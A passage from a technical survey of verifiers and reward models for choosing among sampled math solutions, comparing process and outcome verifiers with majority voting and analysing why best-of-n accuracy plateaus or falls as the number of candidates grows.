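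| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8, average accuracy (%) | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| None (majority voting) | none | 66.2 | not applicable |

The top three rows rank in opposite orders on ProcessBench and in best-of-8. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a different set of benchmarks might well change that order. Continuations and human labels are one point apart in best-of-8 and 16 points apart on ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd is near the bottom on both tests, so a low ProcessBench score doesn't guarantee good selection.

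### What the labels had taught

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor ProcessBench results to the labels, which measure a completer's chance of eventual success rather than the correctness of the current step. A completer can succeed after a wrong step or fail after a correct one, as the pencil example and the eight failed continuations showed, and the two measures differ more on harder problems.

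The scores on individual benchmarks fit this account. On GSM8K, where the completer nearly always succeeds from a sound step, the verifier trained on hard Monte Carlo labels had an F1 of 77.0, compared with 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH it had the lower F1, 20.2 compared with 44.3. On OlympiadBench it accepted only 28.0% of the flawless solutions, while the human-labelled verifier accepted 87.3%. One would expect this if the Monte Carlo method had labelled many sound steps on hard problems as incorrect because the completer couldn't finish from them.

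Zhang and colleagues attribute the same verifier's slight advantage over the human-labelled one in best-of-8 to the test. Best-of-n accuracy depends only on final answers, so choosing a spurious solution earns full credit. A verifier that correctly marks down such solutions can end up choosing a cleaner argument with a wrong answer, while a lenient verifier scores higher by accepting them.

Zhang and colleagues tested how lenient existing verifiers were on ProcessBench solutions with the right answer but at least one wrong step. On the MATH part, a verifier they had trained on PRM800K found the first mistake in 50.0% of these solutions, while the published Math-Shepherd verifier found it in 12.8%. Every process verifier from another group averaged below 30% across the four parts.

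Zhang and colleagues say that leniency "inflates" best-of-n scores. That is true if the score is meant to measure how well a verifier checks steps. For someone who only wants the right answer, accepting a solution that reaches it through faulty steps does no harm, and the score is not inflated. The complaint matters more in tutoring and other uses where someone will rely on the reasoning.

They also looked at which step each verifier scored lowest. The lowest score has the most influence on which solution wins, whether one multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. For four of the published process verifiers, including Math-Shepherd's, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were working largely as outcome verifiers. The labels may encourage this, since the Monte Carlo label on the last step is just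 an answer check and is the only label in the solution with no sampling noise.

The finding suggests why process verifiers can score well in best-of-n tests without being good at judging steps. Developers who tune a verifier for best-of-n accuracy select for whatever predicts whether the final answer is correct, and judging the last line well may be the easiest way to predict that.

### Consensus filtering

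The Qwen team's remedy, consensus filtering, keeps a solution only if two imperfect labellers agree on the location of its first mistake. One labeller uses continuations to find the mistake, and the other is a prompted language model. In the pencil example, the continuations would put the first mistake at step 3, while a competent judge would put it at step 2, so the filter would remove the solution from the training set.

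Only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived the filtering. On ProcessBench, a verifier trained on the survivors did much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed. Filtering probably works because the two labellers tend to make different mistakes, though it can't catch the ones they share. A completer can recover from a bad step, leaving no sign of the error in the label, while a judge reads the step itself but may accept a plausible but wrong argument.

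Filtering also affected whether hard or soft labels worked better. On 3 million unfiltered solutions the two performed about the same, as Wang, Li and colleagues had found. On the 1.5 million left after filtering, hard labels were clearly better on both tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label below 1 on a completely correct step makes it harder for the verifier to separate right from wrong. They also tried counting a step as correct only if more than one, two or up to seven of the eight continuations succeeded, and results got worse as the requirement rose. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better on unfiltered data, where training on them led to 70.1% of steps being classified correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Their test set was small, and they don't say that people labelled it, so the two results are hard to compare.

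The final verifiers, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, beat voting when choosing among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table also includes Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome verifier that the Qwen team released earlier.

| Selection rule | Best-of-8, average accuracy (%) | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.2 | not applicable |
| Process verifier, 7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
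| Process verifier, 72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Outcome verifier, 72B | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Coverage (ceiling) | 74.7 | not applicable |

The smaller process verifier beat voting on all seven benchmarks, though by only 0.4 points on GSM8K. The larger one closed a little over a third of the gap between voting and coverage. On MMLU STEM, where the first verifiers had done badly, it raised accuracy from 73.8% to 81.1%.

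The outcome verifier was only 0.4 points behind the larger process verifier in best-of-8 and ahead of it on four of the seven benchmarks, yet its F1 on ProcessBench was half as high. Being better at finding the first wrong step therefore added very little to selection, at least between these two models. ProcessBench was somewhat unfair to the outcome verifier, which had to score partial solutions even though it was built to judge complete ones.

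A general language model can also select solutions without special training. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, averaged 65.3% when it marked each step and the program chose the solution with the largest share of steps marked correct. When it instead compared complete solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament, it scored 67.6%, the same as the smaller process verifier. A tournament among eight candidates requires seven comparisons, each with a written analysis, so it takes far more compute than one pass of a 7-billion-parameter verifier.

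### Stronger generators and more candidates

The advantage over voting nearly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues switched to a stronger generator, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. With eight solutions per problem, voting averaged 70.2%, the smaller process verifier 69.9% and the larger one 70.7%. All the process verifiers from other groups also scored lower than voting.

The smaller verifier beat voting on five of the seven benchmarks, including by 3.9 points on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. On competition-style mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter verifier could therefore still improve on a vote among solutions from a generator ten times its size. It lost on average because of the general science questions in MMLU STEM, where it scored 76.4% and voting scored 84.9%.

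The outcome verifier faced three generators on the same benchmarks, so its results show the trend most clearly.

| Generator | Majority voting (%) | Outcome verifier, 72B (%) | Coverage (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5 | 66.5 | 72.8 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2 | 68.9 | 74.7 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 70.2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 8% |

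The last column divides the verifier's lead over voting by the gap between voting and coverage. As the generator improves, this gap shrinks, and the verifier closes a smaller share of it. A likely reason is that a better generator makes fewer careless mistakes, so its wrong solutions are harder to tell from its right ones. The verifier also has more correct majorities to overturn by accident. Three generators from one family are too few to establish a general rule, but the Math-Shepherd experiment with the improved Mistral-7B is consistent with the pattern.

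Zhang and colleagues also tested 64 candidates from the smaller mathematics generator on six benchmarks. Voting averaged 56.3%, the smaller process verifier 56.1%, the larger one 59.2% and the outcome verifier 60.5%. This ranking is weak evidence because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and AMC 2023 only 40, yet each counts as much in the average as the 500 MATH problems. The outcome verifier got 11 AIME questions right and the larger process verifier got seven. Those four questions move the average by 2.2 points, more than the 1.3 points between the two verifiers.

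On the 500 MATH problems, both process verifiers scored 87.8%, voting scored 84.2% and the outcome verifier scored 82.0%. The process verifiers' lead of 18 problems over voting is fairly good evidence that step-level training still helped there.

### Process and outcome verifiers in later comparisons

The Math-Shepherd and Qwen results don't show whether step labels are worth producing if the verifier will be used on other kinds of problems. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers on a mixture of chat, mathematics and programming data, and used sampled continuations to produce step labels for the reasoning tasks. In best-of-n tests, process verifiers beat outcome verifiers on the tasks that the step labels targeted, but generalised poorly to others. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend either producing step labels for every task of interest or not relying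 on them. Their conclusion compares the two kinds of verifier and doesn't establish that either is better than a vote.

Lee and colleagues found that process verifiers beat outcome verifiers in mathematics but only matched them across 14 subjects. They also included majority voting as a baseline. In their mathematics test, they trained the verifiers on PRM800K and used them to choose among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An outcome verifier with 1.5 billion parameters scored lower than both majority voting and the process verifier of the same size.

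They also compared verifiers that write a critique before giving a verdict. These generative verifiers score a solution by the probability they assign to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, averaged over several critiques. Generative outcome verifiers, which give one verdict on the whole solution, did best overall across the 14 subjects and did not fall notably behind the other kinds in any subject. Generative process verifiers were not competitive.

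One explanation Lee and colleagues give is that process verifiers learn to assume a solution cannot recover from its first mistake, although a generator may correct the mistake later. To test this, they took the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the total. Process verifiers did particularly badly on these solutions, and the larger verifiers did worse than the smaller ones.

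That share comes to about 521 solutions, which appear to be the same ones that Zhang and colleagues used to measure leniency. Zhang and colleagues counted it as a success when a verifier found the mistake, whereas Lee and colleagues counted it as a success when a verifier accepted the solution, because its answer was right. Much of the disagreement over which kind of verifier is better results from this difference in scoring. Best-of-n accuracy follows the second convention.

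Lee and colleagues' other explanation is the length of solutions. A process verifier that combines step scores has more chances to reject a good solution when there are more steps. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it accepts 82% of flawless 10-step solutions but only 45% of flawless 40-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a process verifier's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome verifier's error stays below a fixed limit. The result for outcome verifiers is partly assumed, because the proof depends on the variation in their error not growing with length.

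The evidence from Lee and colleagues' experiments is mixed. Generative process verifiers improved less on voting in subjects with longer solutions (correlation −0.61 across subjects). For ordinary process verifiers the correlation was near zero (−0.06), although they judged individual solutions less accurately as length increased. Lee and colleagues recommend ordinary process verifiers when solutions are short, labels are clean and answers are needed quickly.

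They also checked whether outcome verifiers had simply memorised answers. When they replaced each solution's intermediate steps with steps from other solutions but kept its last step, the outcome verifiers became much less accurate, and the larger ones lost more accuracy than the smaller ones. Training on final answers alone had therefore taught them to use the steps, as DeepMind had suspected in 2022.

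More recent work tries to learn step scores with less step-level supervision than the Qwen verifiers had. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its method, RSP, scored 9.2% higher on ProcessBench than a supervised process verifier trained in the same setup. RSP also beat a Qwen process verifier by 4.2% on the MATH part, but the Qwen verifier remained the strongest overall, and the paper concludes that step annotations are still particularly important for finding mistakes. ProcessBench can't compare RSP with majority voting, because a vote on final answers can't locate a wrong step. A better ProcessBench score is also not enough to predict that RSP would beat a vote, since the Qwen outcome verifier selected solutions almost as well as a process verifier with twice its F1.

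## Measured accuracy as the number of samples grows

In most of their tests, the Qwen researchers chose among eight candidates, and their largest pool was 64. Coverage keeps rising well beyond 64 candidates, but accuracy does not always do so. In experiments with larger pools, accuracy has kept rising up to the largest n tested, levelled off, or peaked and then fallen. In earlier OpenAI experiments, accuracy with an outcome verifier fell beyond 400 candidates, while a process verifier's lead over majority voting was still growing at 1,860.

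### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown and colleagues (2024) tested the largest number of samples. They had both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct write 10,000 solutions to each of 128 GSM8K problems and 128 MATH problems, then applied majority voting, best-of-n and weighted voting to random subsets of the solutions to each problem.

On MATH, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection rule that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the gap between coverage and accuracy grew from 42 points to 57. The number of problems with no correct candidate fell from about 22 to 2, while the rule answered about one more problem correctly.

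Brown and colleagues present the GSM8K results as a chart, in which accuracy flattens in the same way under all three rules. Coverage did not limit accuracy there, because by 10,000 samples both models had reached the reference answer on nearly every problem. The paper gives three different starting points for the plateau: before 100 samples, at around 100, and beyond several hundred.

Coverage itself grew regularly enough for Brown and colleagues to fit a curve to it. If c is the coverage with k samples, then for most models and tasks

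$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b})$$

where a and b are fitted constants, both negative. The two MATH figures alone would give b ≈ −0.54. Each tenfold increase in samples would then divide −ln c, which is roughly the share of problems still unsolved, by about 3.5.

When a program can check every attempt, drawing more samples directly increases the number of problems solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with test suites, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Mathematics problems with plain numerical answers have no such checker, so the gain depends on the rule for selecting an answer from the samples.

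The accuracy of majority voting has to level off as the number of samples grows, because the vote converges to the answer the generator gives most often. Best-of-n does not have this limit in principle, because it can select a correct answer that appears only once if the verifier scores it highest. The level at which its accuracy stops improving therefore depends on the verifier.

The verifier here was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, a general reward model. According to *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), its developers trained it on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and on ten sets of response pairs with the better one marked. Brown and colleagues chose it because it scored 97.3% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models. But RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses,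 which is much easier than finding the best of several thousand.

ArmoRM is a general reward model, not a specialised mathematics verifier like those Cobbe and colleagues or Lightman and colleagues built. In the experiment, voting and ArmoRM both stopped improving after about a hundred samples, but a specialised verifier might not stop there.

The samples probably included well-reasoned solutions that a better verifier could have selected. Even on the five GSM8K problems that the smaller model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of the 15 solutions that Brown and colleagues read had sound reasoning. They did not check MATH solutions this way, and lucky guesses may be more common there.

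The test set also has only 128 problems, so an accuracy of 41% has a standard error of 4.3 points, and a gain of one problem could easily have been a loss of one with a different set. "Plateau" describes the curve accurately, but a slow rise or a slight fall would look much the same. The chart's error bands cover only the choice of subset of samples, so they shrink to zero at 10,000 samples, where every subset is the whole pool.

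### Different verifiers up to 64 samples

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested much smaller pools but varied both the generator and the verifier. They also proposed a new way to turn sampled continuations into step labels. If a share s of the continuations from a step reaches the right answer, the label is

$$y = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1 - s + s\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

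The constant η sets how much a few successes raise a step's label. The formula gives the soft label s when η is near zero and the hard label when η is very large. In the pencil example, the step "So she buys two packs" had a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. Its new label would be 0.48 with η = 2 and 0.86 with η = 10.

The verifiers were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. To train them, Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected about 260,000 solutions with 1.5 million step labels from each of two generators, Mistral-MetaMath-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. A solution's score was its lowest step score. The table gives best-of-n accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, in percent. The number in brackets after each generator's name is its accuracy with a single solution. The figures for the first two generators are averages over five runs.

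| Generator | Verifier | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B (29.4) | 1B process, new labels | 32.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B (29.4) | 3B process, new labels | 35.6 | 37.7 | 38.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B (29.4) | 8B process, new labels | 34.8 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B (66.2) | 8B process, new labels | 69.1 | 70.4 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 70.4 |
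| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B (66.2) | 8B process, soft labels | 67.5 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B (66.2) | 8B process, hard labels | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL (51.0) | 8B process, new labels | 52.6 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL (51.0) | 8B outcome | 52.6 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 53.4 |

All three outcomes appear in this study. With Mistral's solutions, the two larger verifiers kept gaining up to 64 candidates, while the smallest stopped at 16. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that the 1-billion-parameter verifier suffers from "severe reward hacking". Reward hacking, also known as over-optimisation, means that selection exploits flaws in an imperfect score at the expense of true accuracy.

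"Severe" seems too strong a word for this drop. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, from 37.0% to 36.3%, and the reported figure of about 2% is that drop as a proportion of the starting value. The standard deviations over the five runs were 0.6 and 0.9 points, so the curve is as consistent with a plateau as with a decline. The comparison with the 3-billion-parameter verifier is much clearer. Accuracy with that verifier, which was trained on the same data, rose by 3.0 points over the same range, so the small verifier was missing available improvements.

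On GSM8K, accuracy with the smallest verifier levelled off at about 84% at 32 candidates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think reward hacking was milder there because easy problems produce fewer wrong candidates.

The evidence for a decline is stronger with OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a generator trained on 14 million mathematics problems. The verifiers used with it were trained on output from the weaker DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Between 16 and 64 candidates, accuracy fell by 1.0 points with soft labels and by 0.9 with hard labels. Both drops are more than twice the standard error estimated from variation between runs. With the new labels, accuracy stayed level from eight candidates on. At 64 candidates, accuracy with every verifier was still at least two points higher than with a single solution.

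Accuracy fell most when the outcome verifier chose among solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The verifier was trained on solutions by Mistral, a weaker generator, and when it chose among Mistral's solutions, accuracy rose steadily from 34.3% with four candidates to 39.3% with 64. With DeepSeek's solutions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, or nine problems, between 16 and 64 candidates. On GSM8K, it ended at 88.1%, about the same as the 88.2% that DeepSeek scored with a single solution. The process verifier with the new labels was also trained on Mistral's solutions, but its accuracy kept rising on both benchmarks. These results come without standard deviations, though, and chance could account for much of the nine-problem drop.

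Zhang, Wang and colleagues also mention reward hacking when DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct was the generator, but average accuracy on MATH fell only slightly, and for only two of the four verifiers. Between 32 and 64 candidates, the soft-label verifier dropped from 51.2% to 50.9% and the outcome verifier from 51.6% to 51.5%, while the other two gained slightly. The study doesn't report majority voting for any of these pools, so it is unclear whether the verifiers that kept gaining were also better than a vote.

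### Easy problems

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-n with voting. A first test on MATH paired four open generators with four existing verifiers and drew ten candidates per problem. For most generators, best-of-n beat voting by less than 5 points. With the smallest generator, Qwen2.5-3B, best-of-n scored lower than voting with all four verifiers.

Li and colleagues then kept the two best verifiers, both from Skywork. One is a reward model that gives a single score to a whole response, and the other is a process verifier. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how many of ten samples the generator got right on each problem. The table shows how many of the 500 MATH problems each rule solved with 128 samples from Qwen2.5-3B, calculated from the paper's percentages.

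| Level | Problems | Majority voting | Whole-response model | Process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nine or ten samples right) | 163 | 161 | 162 | 144 |
| 2 | 83 | 82 | 77 | 59 |
| 3 | 56 | 45 | 39 | 44 |
| 4 | 65 | 32 | 38 | 35 |
| 5 (none or one right) | 133 | 7 | 23 | 29 |
| All | 500 | 327 | 339 | 311 |

On the two easiest levels, the process verifier solved 40 fewer problems than voting, and on the two hardest it solved 25 more. It did worse overall because it rejected correct answers that voting would have chosen. Lightman and colleagues also compared verifiers across difficulty levels, but their process verifier did not show this weakness on easy problems.

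Some of this pattern follows from the way Li and colleagues sorted the problems. Voting is almost certain to succeed when nine samples in ten are right and nearly always fails when at most one in ten is, so a verifier has little room to do better in the first case or worse in the second. To get around this, they repeated the comparison using MATH's own difficulty levels, which don't depend on any generator. The process verifier still scored lower than voting on the easiest level (79% against 93%) and higher on the hardest (46% against 37%), so the sorting doesn't explain the whole effect, at least for this verifier on MATH.

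Li and colleagues describe the verifiers' losses to voting on easy problems as prevalent across datasets, but the losses were much smaller elsewhere. On 500 GSM8K problems, the process verifier solved about five fewer than voting on the easiest level, which contains 356 problems, but scored higher overall, 87.8% to 83.2%. On 200 OlympiadBench problems, with 32 samples each, it did no worse than voting on the easy levels. The whole-response model lost three problems on the second-easiest level there, but that level has only 15.

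### Larger pools and higher temperatures

Li and colleagues also varied the number of samples from Qwen2.5-3B. Best-of-n accuracy with the whole-response model rose from 64% with 16 samples to 67% with 32, then fell to 66% with 64 and 63% with 128. Voting accuracy stayed between 64% and 65% throughout.

The best-of-n figures fall 4 points after their peak, but accuracy varies too much between runs for four single measurements to distinguish a decline from a plateau. When Li and colleagues ran best-of-n five times with the process verifier, accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%. The results by difficulty level also give 67.8%, almost 5 points above the 63%, for what appears to be the same generator, verifier and number of samples. Li and colleagues describe the overall result as a plateau starting at about 30 samples, while coverage continues to rise.

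As further evidence that selection gets worse, they counted how often the chosen answer changed from right to wrong as they added samples. These changes became more frequent, and were more common with verifiers than with voting. A larger pool can therefore make a verifier select a wrong answer in place of a correct one. But the count doesn't establish a net loss in accuracy, because it leaves out changes from wrong to right, which must roughly offset the others when accuracy plateaus.

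The third experiment kept the number of samples fixed and raised the sampling temperature, which makes the candidates more varied. With both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.1-8B, best-of-n accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, while voting accuracy and coverage hardly changed until the temperature passed about 0.9. The wrong answers also became more scattered at higher temperatures, as measured over 16 samples on each of 200 questions.

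In these experiments, raising the temperature seems to have lowered the verifier's accuracy without increasing coverage. A temperature chosen to maximise coverage may therefore be too high for best-of-n, and finding the best value probably requires testing with the actual verifier.

### The curves side by side

The shape of a measured curve depends partly on the largest number of candidates tested. If Cobbe and colleagues had stopped at 400, accuracy would have appeared to keep rising. The gains that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found up to 64 candidates are therefore weak evidence of what would happen at a thousand. Averaging over several pool sizes hides the shape altogether. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, for example, reports only the mean accuracy over pools of 8 to 128 candidates.

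Only three of the experiments in the table used more than a thousand samples, and each had a different result. They differ in generator, verifier, benchmark and training data, so comparing them can't show which of these caused the different results. The more controlled comparisons, which used up to 64 samples, suggest that accuracy is more likely to keep rising if the verifier is large enough and was trained on solutions from the generator whose outputs it ranks. Where accuracy fell in those comparisons, it fell by less than 2 points, so the main drawback of oversampling was wasted computation.

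| Study | Generator | Verifier | Largest n | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues (2021), GSM8K | GPT-3, 6B | Outcome, 6B | 3,200 | Decline after 400 |
| Lightman and colleagues (2023), MATH | Model based on GPT-4 | Process, human step labels | 1,860 | Continued gain |
| Lightman and colleagues (2023), easiest fifth of MATH | Model based on GPT-4 | Outcome | 1,860 | Slight decline |
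| Brown and colleagues, GSM8K and MATH | Llama-3-Instruct, 8B and 70B | ArmoRM, a general reward model | 10,000 | Plateau from roughly 100 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, MATH | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Process, 3B and 8B | 64 | Continued gain |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, MATH | Mistral-MetaMath-7B | Process, 1B | 64 | Plateau or slight decline after 16 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, MATH | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | Process, 8B | 64 | Plateau from 8 with the new labels, decline of about 1 point after 16 with the others |
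| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Process, 8B, new labels | 64 | Continued gain |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | Outcome, 8B | 64 | Decline of 1.8 points after 16 |
| Li and colleagues, MATH | Qwen2.5-3B | Skywork whole-response model | 128 | Plateau from about 30, with large variation between runs |

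## Why selection by a verifier can fail at large n

Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall in accuracy at large n to adversarial solutions. These solutions are selected because the program takes the one with the highest score, which favors wrong solutions that the verifier overrates. The word "adversarial" doesn't imply that the generator is trying to fool the verifier, since a frozen generator never receives the scores and samples its thousandth solution in the same way as its first.

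Suppose one solution in 1,000 is wrong but outscores every correct one. Anyone who tests the verifier on randomly chosen solutions will think it nearly perfect. Yet a pool of 1,000 candidates contains at least one such solution 63% of the time, and best-of-n then selects it.

### A problem on which accuracy collapses

The arithmetic is easy to follow on a single invented problem. Of the generator's solutions to it, 30% are correct and score 0.9, 69% contain an ordinary mistake and score 0.5, and 1% are adversarial and score 0.99. Best-of-n succeeds if the pool has no adversarial solution and at least one correct one. The chance of having no adversarial solution is 0.99ⁿ, but this includes the pools that hold nothing but ordinary mistakes, which have probability 0.69ⁿ. Subtracting them gives

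$$P(\text{correct}) = 0.99^n - 0.69^n$$

| Candidates | Pool has a correct solution | Pool has an adversarial solution | Best-of-n accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 88% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 37% |
| 400 | 100% | 98% | 2% |

Accuracy peaks at ten candidates. By then the pool almost always contains a correct solution, so further sampling adds little, while each new candidate has a 1% chance of being adversarial. At about 120 candidates, accuracy has fallen back to 30%, the same as for a single guess.

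If adversarial solutions were a hundred times rarer, at one in 10,000, the peak would move only from 10 candidates to 23, but accuracy would not fall to 50% until about 6,900 candidates, instead of 69. An experimenter who stopped at 256 candidates would measure 97% accuracy and reasonably conclude that it had plateaued.

The verifier in this example is good by the usual standard, since it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one 98.6% of the time. ArmoRM could therefore have a similar weakness despite its 97.3% accuracy on a test of such pairs.

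### Why a benchmark average falls so little

Researchers have measured much smaller declines than this, usually a point or two. One reason may be that only a few problems in a benchmark have adversarial solutions that the generator is likely to produce. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and five are like the one above. On the other 95, the generator is also right 30% of the time, but every wrong solution scores 0.5.

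| Candidates | Solved, of the 5 problems with adversarial solutions | Solved, of the other 95 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| 19 | 4.1 | 94.9 | 99.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 95.0 | 95.1 |

The total falls by only 4 points from its peak, although the verifier goes from selecting a correct answer on most of the five problems to selecting one on almost none.

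The average can even keep rising while accuracy on the five problems collapses. If the generator solved 20 of the 95 problems only once in a hundred attempts, the total solved would be 79 with ten candidates, 90 with a hundred and 95 with 400, because gains on those 20 would outweigh the losses on the five. A rising benchmark curve therefore doesn't show that a larger pool is safe for any particular problem.

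### Competing tails

Real verifiers give many more than three different scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, generalise the argument to almost any continuous distribution of scores. Let p be the share of the generator's solutions to a given problem that are correct. A pool of n candidates then has about np correct solutions and n(1 − p) wrong ones, and best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct solution outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

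The first gains depend on how the verifier ranks ordinary pairs. If q is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one, going from one candidate to two changes accuracy by

$$p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

This is positive whenever q is above one half. In the worked problem it is 0.20, which takes accuracy from 30% to 50%.

With a very large pool, the typical scores of correct and incorrect solutions stop mattering. The highest score in each group comes from its upper tail, the rare solutions with unusually high scores, and the group with the heavier tail supplies the submitted answer. As n grows, that answer approaches the highest-scoring solution the generator can write, so accuracy on a single problem usually ends near 0% or near 100%.

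Yano and colleagues combine the two conditions into four phases. The last column gives the condition for each phase when scores are Gaussian, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for correct solutions and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones.

| Better in random pairs | Heavier upper tail | Typical accuracy curve | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | Correct solutions | Steady rise | $\mu_c > \mu_w$, $\sigma_c \ge \sigma_w$ |
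| Wrong solutions | Correct solutions | Fall, then recovery | $\mu_c < \mu_w$, $\sigma_c > \sigma_w$ |
| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Rise, then fall | $\mu_c > \mu_w$, $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$ |
| Wrong solutions | Wrong solutions | Steady fall | $\mu_c < \mu_w$, $\sigma_c \le \sigma_w$ |

Yano and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when accuracy rises and then falls as n grows. Accuracy can also settle between 0% and 100% if the two tails are evenly matched. With Gaussian scores, this happens only if the two distributions are identical, so the scores carry no information about correctness and accuracy stays at p.

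On this account, benchmark averages may also plateau because accuracy approaches 100% on some problems and 0% on the rest as n grows. The average then levels off at the share of problems on which the verifier gives its highest scores to correct solutions. Such a plateau would not mean that the verifier is guessing, since its choices would be consistently right or consistently wrong on each problem.

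### When the wrong solutions catch up

For Gaussian scores, the highest of m draws is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. A wider spread therefore raises the maximum a little more each time the pool grows, while a higher mean gives only a fixed head start. Setting the two maxima equal, and ignoring the difference between np, n(1 − p) and n, gives the size at which wrong solutions catch up:

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

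With a mean gap of 1, the crossover n* is about 23 if the standard deviations differ by 0.4, about 260 if they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. Small errors in estimating the standard deviations can therefore change n* by orders of magnitude.

Yano and colleagues call n* a crossover scale rather than the exact best number of candidates, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the correct scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the wrong scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3, and 30% of solutions are correct. The formula gives n* = 260, but a direct calculation shows that accuracy peaks at 51% with about 20 candidates and falls to about 44% by 260. In their simulations, they found that n* matched the best number well, so the match must depend on the settings.

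The theory also explains why accuracy can rise slowly even when the scores of correct solutions have the heavier tail. The chance of having no correct candidate shrinks exponentially with n, but with an imperfect verifier and Gaussian scores, the error rate shrinks only as a power of n. If the correct scores have 1.2 times the standard deviation of the wrong ones, drawing ten times as many samples divides the error rate by about 2.8, ignoring slower-changing factors.

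This analysis assumes that the candidates are independent and that n is large enough for the approximations to hold. The crossover formula also assumes Gaussian scores, which is a strong assumption because the formula depends on the extreme tail, where any data set has the fewest points.

### Real verifier scores

To study real scores, Yano and colleagues used six general reward models, all near the top of a public ranking, to score solutions published by Brown and colleagues. The published pools contain 10,000 solutions per problem and cover 2,878 problem-generator pairs from GSM8K, MATH, a set of formal proofs and a set of programming tasks.

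Correct solutions had the higher mean score on 89% of the pairs. On 71% of the pairs, correct solutions had the higher mean and wrong solutions had the larger variance, which together are the condition for reward hacking when scores are Gaussian. Yano and colleagues take this as possible evidence that reward hacking is common in practice.

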